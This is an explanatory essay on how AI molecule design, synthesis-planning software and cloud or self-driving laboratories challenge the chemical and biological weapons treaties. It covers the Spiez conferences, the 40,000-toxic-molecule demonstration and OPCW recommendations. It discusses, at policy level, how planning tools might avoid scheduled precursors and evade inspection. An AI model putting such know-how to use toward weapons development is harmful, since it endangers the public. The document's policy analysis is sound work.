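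The organisers also saw new opportunities for oversight and verification, though they did not specify them. One may be that a central laboratory can keep records of its customers and their orders. The organisers suggested that governments, industry and universities work together on oversight.

They were less successful at judging which technology was urgent. In 2018 they thought 3D printers might require a swift response, while cloud services would affect the treaties over a longer period. By 2022 the fears about 3D printing had not come true, and the organisers were paying much more attention to computing.

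### What changed by 2022 and 2024

Brackmann and colleagues finished their article shortly before the fifth conference, so it draws on the first four. They wrote that convergence now involved many more sciences and branches of engineering, and that reviewers should not examine technologies in isolation. Some developments needed constant monitoring, but the organisers could set aside those that seemed to have very little direct effect on the treaties.

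AI had become far more prominent. At the 2021 workshop, a speaker had described how drug-discovery software could propose toxic compounds instead of medicines. Brackmann and colleagues called such work a wake-up call, but pointed out that the CWC would still ban any of these compounds as a weapon.

The sixth conference, in 2024, covered more precise ways of editing molecules, new manufacturing methods, drug delivery and automated laboratories. It also covered "threat-agnostic" biodefence, in which scientists test an unknown sample for dangerous properties without first having to match it to a list of known pathogens. Spiez Laboratory reported that such methods were also being developed for toxins. Trapp worried that inspectors who look for listed substances can miss new ones, and these methods may help with that. For now they are an aid to detection, and no state has to accept them in an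 inspection.

Spiez Laboratory's summary of the conference was cautious about AI. Machine learning could search huge numbers of possible molecules efficiently, but scientists still had to confirm the results with experiments, which laboratories were increasingly automating. Anyone who wanted to misuse the advances would have to test and develop them further, and usually only states had the resources to do so.

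The organisers had reached a similar view of non-state groups in 2016 and 2018, but they stressed tacit knowledge then and put more weight on resources in 2024. Both barriers depend on how much skilled work people still have to do themselves, and the conference had already discussed an AI system that could plan a chemical synthesis and control the equipment to carry it out.

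## How AI and automated laboratories change the problem

Trapp seems to have published little about AI, but he wrote about automation early, and some of that work also applies to AI.

### What Trapp has said

In his 2008 article for the Arms Control Association, Trapp gave automated synthesis and screening as one reason chemistry and biology were overlapping more. He also noted that biologists were increasingly using information technology and engineering principles, but he did not mention AI.

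Trapp's most recent discussion of AI appears to be the introduction to *21st Century Prometheus*, a book he edited with Maurizio Martellini of the University of Insubria in Italy. Martellini and Trapp (2020) count AI among the methods that scientists combine where chemistry meets biology. They see risk shifting from materials and equipment to information, and suggest that AI's ability to analyse huge amounts of data could make materials less essential to a threat. But their example is a computer worm that attacks critical infrastructure, which has little to do with designing poisons.

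Martellini and Trapp write that cloud manufacturing, in which a company makes chemicals or biological products to a distant customer's order, helps capabilities spread around the world. They think that people who use such tools still need theoretical understanding and tacit knowledge. They want the CWC's checks on unscheduled chemicals to take account of cloud manufacturing, 3D printing and biological processes. They also warn that people tend to exaggerate when they assess a technology early, while excitement is high, and that regulators may then adopt rules they regret.

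In 2008 Trapp concentrated on inspections. The 2020 introduction still treats the treaties' basic structure as sound, but it expresses doubt that governments can stop the technology from spreading. It puts more weight on professional ethics, self-regulation by industry and society's ability to recover from an attack. It is impossible to tell which of these views began with Trapp. The text also predates the AI systems that can now plan and run experiments, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks of them.

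### AI that proposes molecules

Drug companies use AI to propose molecules that might treat a disease without poisoning the patient. In 2020 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE invited one of these companies, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals of North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse the technology. Its scientists later wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us", as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina decided to test whether their software could propose toxic molecules.

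In less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules. Among them were a well-known nerve agent, other known chemical weapons and many new structures, some of which the software rated as more toxic than the nerve agent. Nobody made any of the molecules. King's College London described all 40,000 as highly toxic, but for the new ones that was only a prediction. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow down the results or test any of the substances.

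The company presented the work at the 2021 workshop. Urbina and Ekins then published it in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, and the team briefed the White House's science office. In the organisers' own article that year, Brackmann and colleagues called the demonstration a wake-up call, but their judgement was not independent because Invernizzi co-wrote both articles. Urbina and his co-authors proposed safeguards including checks on who may use sensitive models, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and ethics training for computing students as well as scientists.

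Marc-Michael Blum replied in *No chemical killer AI (yet)* (2022). In Brackmann and colleagues' summary of his argument, anyone who wants a chemical weapon would find it easier to make a known agent than to work out how to make a new one. A new agent would also be just as illegal. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, more bluntly called the fear of new agents unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them".

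Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the software made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

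Blum's argument is convincing when applied to terrorists, who have little reason to want a new molecule when existing ones are enough. It is less convincing for a state that wants an agent its enemies cannot easily detect or treat. The Soviet Union, for example, already had nerve agents when it developed the Novichoks.

For such a state, design software widens the gap that Trapp saw in the schedules. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a temporary working group, estimates that known chemical warfare agents have thousands of close relatives that might be as lethal but fall outside current controls. Inspectors who look for scheduled chemicals would not be looking for these. The state would still have to find out which of the software's predictions were right, and would then face the production and delivery problems that Trapp described in 2008.

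### AI that plans laboratory work

Other software helps chemists decide how to make a molecule. It works backwards from the target to simpler starting materials and suggests conditions for each step. Companies and universities use it to save time in ordinary research.

The OPCW group warned that planning software might also find ways to make known agents without scheduled precursors. The schedules include precursors partly so that declarations and trade records can give early warning. Inspectors on routine visits would be less likely to notice a programme that avoided these precursors. The group called these possibilities "blind spots" in verification.

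The Spiez organisers stressed in 2016 and 2018 that tacit knowledge was a barrier. AI also weakens this barrier, because it can now do part of the planning that used to take long experience at the bench. The newest systems can work toward a goal for long periods, try several approaches at once, and coordinate design and testing with little guidance. Starting materials and equipment are still difficult to get, and a plan that looks good may fail in the laboratory.

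It is hard to say how far the barrier has fallen, because the OPCW group relied mainly on published reviews, not on trials of how much further an unskilled person gets with AI. The group repeatedly cites a review of AI and synthetic biology by Cindy Groff-Vindman and colleagues (2025). In *Governing the AI–biotech convergence*, Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2026) call for adaptive and resilient regulation, but five of them also worked on the 2025 review, so the two articles are not independent.

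Oversight of the software is patchy. Some companies sell access to their tools with few or no checks on customers. Other tools are open source, so anyone can run them on their own computer without a provider seeing their queries.

### Laboratories that work at a distance

Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, robots at the provider's site handle the materials, and the customers receive the data. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. Some laboratories combine the two, so a distant user sets a goal and the system decides how to pursue it.

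In 2018 the Spiez organisers expected cloud services to affect the treaties only in the longer term. By April 2025 Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories. The OPCW group found that self-driving laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but that commercial equipment was making them easier to set up and run.

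Governments have long watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment as a warning sign, but a cloud laboratory's customer need not buy either. When the laboratory and the customer are in different countries, the laboratory's government may know nothing about the customer, whose own government may know nothing about the experiment. Kolja Brockmann and colleagues at SIPRI pointed out in May 2025 that cloud laboratory work can involve transfers of both materials and technology, which complicates export controls.

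CWC declarations do not fill this gap. A laboratory that makes a few grams of an unscheduled compound is far below the OCPF thresholds, whose origins Trapp traced in 2013. With remote laboratories, the person who designs an experiment and the site where it is carried out may also be under different governments.

On the other hand, laboratory quantities are enough for research but not for most military uses, and someone would have to ship any product to the customer. The provider can also check customers' identities, keep records and refuse an order, though these checks would not stop a government that built its own automated laboratory for a secret programme. Alexander Tobias and Adam Wahab, who reviewed self-driving laboratories in 2025, considered the safety and security concerns manageable if people remained accountable and operators guarded against cyberattacks.

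Someone who makes a chemical agent must still find a way to use it. Martellini and Trapp recall that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had set up a pilot production line but never developed an effective way to spread the sarin. Better automated chemistry would not have solved that problem.

### What the OPCW's working group recommended

The OPCW's Director-General set up the AI working group to advise on risks and uses. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and worked through 2025. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings, in Shanghai. The members agreed on 16 recommendations by consensus and published them in March 2026.

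They concluded that AI was already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the CWC, and that any single assessment would soon be out of date. They therefore want the OPCW to keep monitoring the field, run exercises with automated laboratories, and hire data scientists and software engineers.

The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it would have to rely largely on persuasion. The group recommends that staff keep a list of companies that offer planning tools, especially those that do not check their users, and explain the treaty-related risks to them. It also wants a list of warning signs that would help governments recognise misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions or attempts to hide a user's identity.

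Companies would see many of these signs before any government did. Some signs would also be hard to interpret. One is rapid work on new compounds without a clear commercial or research reason, but drug companies work quickly on new compounds every day and often keep their reasons secret.

The group was more concrete about how AI could help with verification. It recommends that the OPCW use AI to:

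- digitise, translate and search governments' declarations, with staff checking the results
- look for inconsistencies in declarations, and study satellite images and other public information
- identify chemicals from instrument readings, including readings from sensors on drones
- map the close relatives of known warfare agents and predict how toxic, stable and detectable they would be

In an essay in *Science and Technology for Monitoring and Investigation of WMD Compliance* (Borrett, Hanham and colleagues, 2020), Jonathan Forman, a former OPCW science adviser, discussed how digital records and AI could simplify declarations. He stressed that the OPCW must validate such tools first, because states might base serious decisions on the results. The editors thank Trapp for commenting on parts of the volume, though this does not show what he thought of Forman's proposals. In 2008, Trapp had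 urged the OPCW to make the best use of new technology in its inspections.

Mapping chemicals related to known agents could help address one of Trapp's complaints, that inspectors' official database covers only scheduled chemicals. If AI can predict how an instrument would respond to an unlisted compound, inspectors might recognise it without a reference sample. But member states decided what inspectors may look for, and would have to agree to a wider search. The OPCW would also have to guard the results closely, since a map of likely new agents would help anyone trying to make them.

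None of the 16 recommendations would change the schedules, the tonnage thresholds or the duty to declare. AI may help staff read declarations faster and notice mistakes in them, but drug plants with highly relevant equipment and small output would still not have to make declarations, and neither would most cloud laboratories.

### Biological design tools and limits on access

AI can also propose proteins, including poisonous ones. The CWC would cover a newly designed poisonous protein as a toxic chemical. It is less clear whether the BWC would cover one with no counterpart in nature, because that treaty bans toxins "whatever their origin" but does not define "toxin". Martellini and Trapp raised a similar question about artificial DNA made with components not found in natural DNA, and argued that members should read the BWC's definition of a biological weapon to include it.

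The BWC has no inspectors or scientific board to follow such work, so much depends on the companies and scientists who build the tools. Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues (2025) listed the abilities of biological AI models that would cause the most concern. They proposed that developers test for these abilities and add safeguards to models that could substantially help someone planning serious harm. Their list is not evidence that a model has already helped anyone make a weapon. In the same year, the US National Academies brought journal editors and scientific societies together to discuss when publishing such research might be too risky.

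One of the main ways companies can reduce the risk is to limit access, by verifying who a customer is, asking what the work is for, blocking dangerous requests, or reserving the most capable tools for approved users. The OPCW group thought that measures proposed for biology might also suit companies that sell chemical planning software. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already discuss chemical and biological risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, including the risk that general-purpose AI could make chemical weapons easier to design.

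Such limits work only where a company controls access, so they do not affect a specialised model that someone has already downloaded. A determined user who is refused by a strict provider may also turn to a laxer one. The limits restrict legitimate researchers too, who ask many of the same questions about toxicity as people with bad intentions. Neither treaty specifies what checks companies must make, so each member state has to write its own rules, and a customer can look for a provider in another country.

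### Worst cases and present weapons

Some specialists think this debate gets too much attention. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, an August article on the US website War on the Rocks, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that imagined AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, an old choking agent, in Ukraine. They see a repeat of the years after the September 2001 attacks, when untested scenarios from people in other fields drowned out specialists in these weapons.

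Arnold and Mauroni also describe how the United States has lost places where such specialists could challenge weak claims. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and the military cancelled a regular conference after 2023. They want officials to make more use of data on current weapons and to define more clearly how government works with companies and researchers.

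Gunnar Jeremias, who has led research on biological arms control at Hamburg University, asked in slides for a 2026 meeting whether AI was really a "game changer" or "old wine in new skins". He noted that people had said much the same about genome editing and synthetic biology. The record of the Spiez workshops gives his doubt some support, since early fears about 3D printing did not come true. But unlike a 3D printer, AI can take over some of the planning and decisions that used to require a skilled chemist.

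The use of chloropicrin fits Blum's point that an attacker does not need a new agent, but it is weak evidence of what a state might develop in secret over the next ten years. Arnold and Mauroni argue mainly about how Washington should set priorities. Their case is strongest against devoting scarce expertise to elaborate scenarios, and much weaker against the OPCW group's proposals for identifying chemicals and checking declarations, which would help inspectors deal with old weapons as well as new ones.
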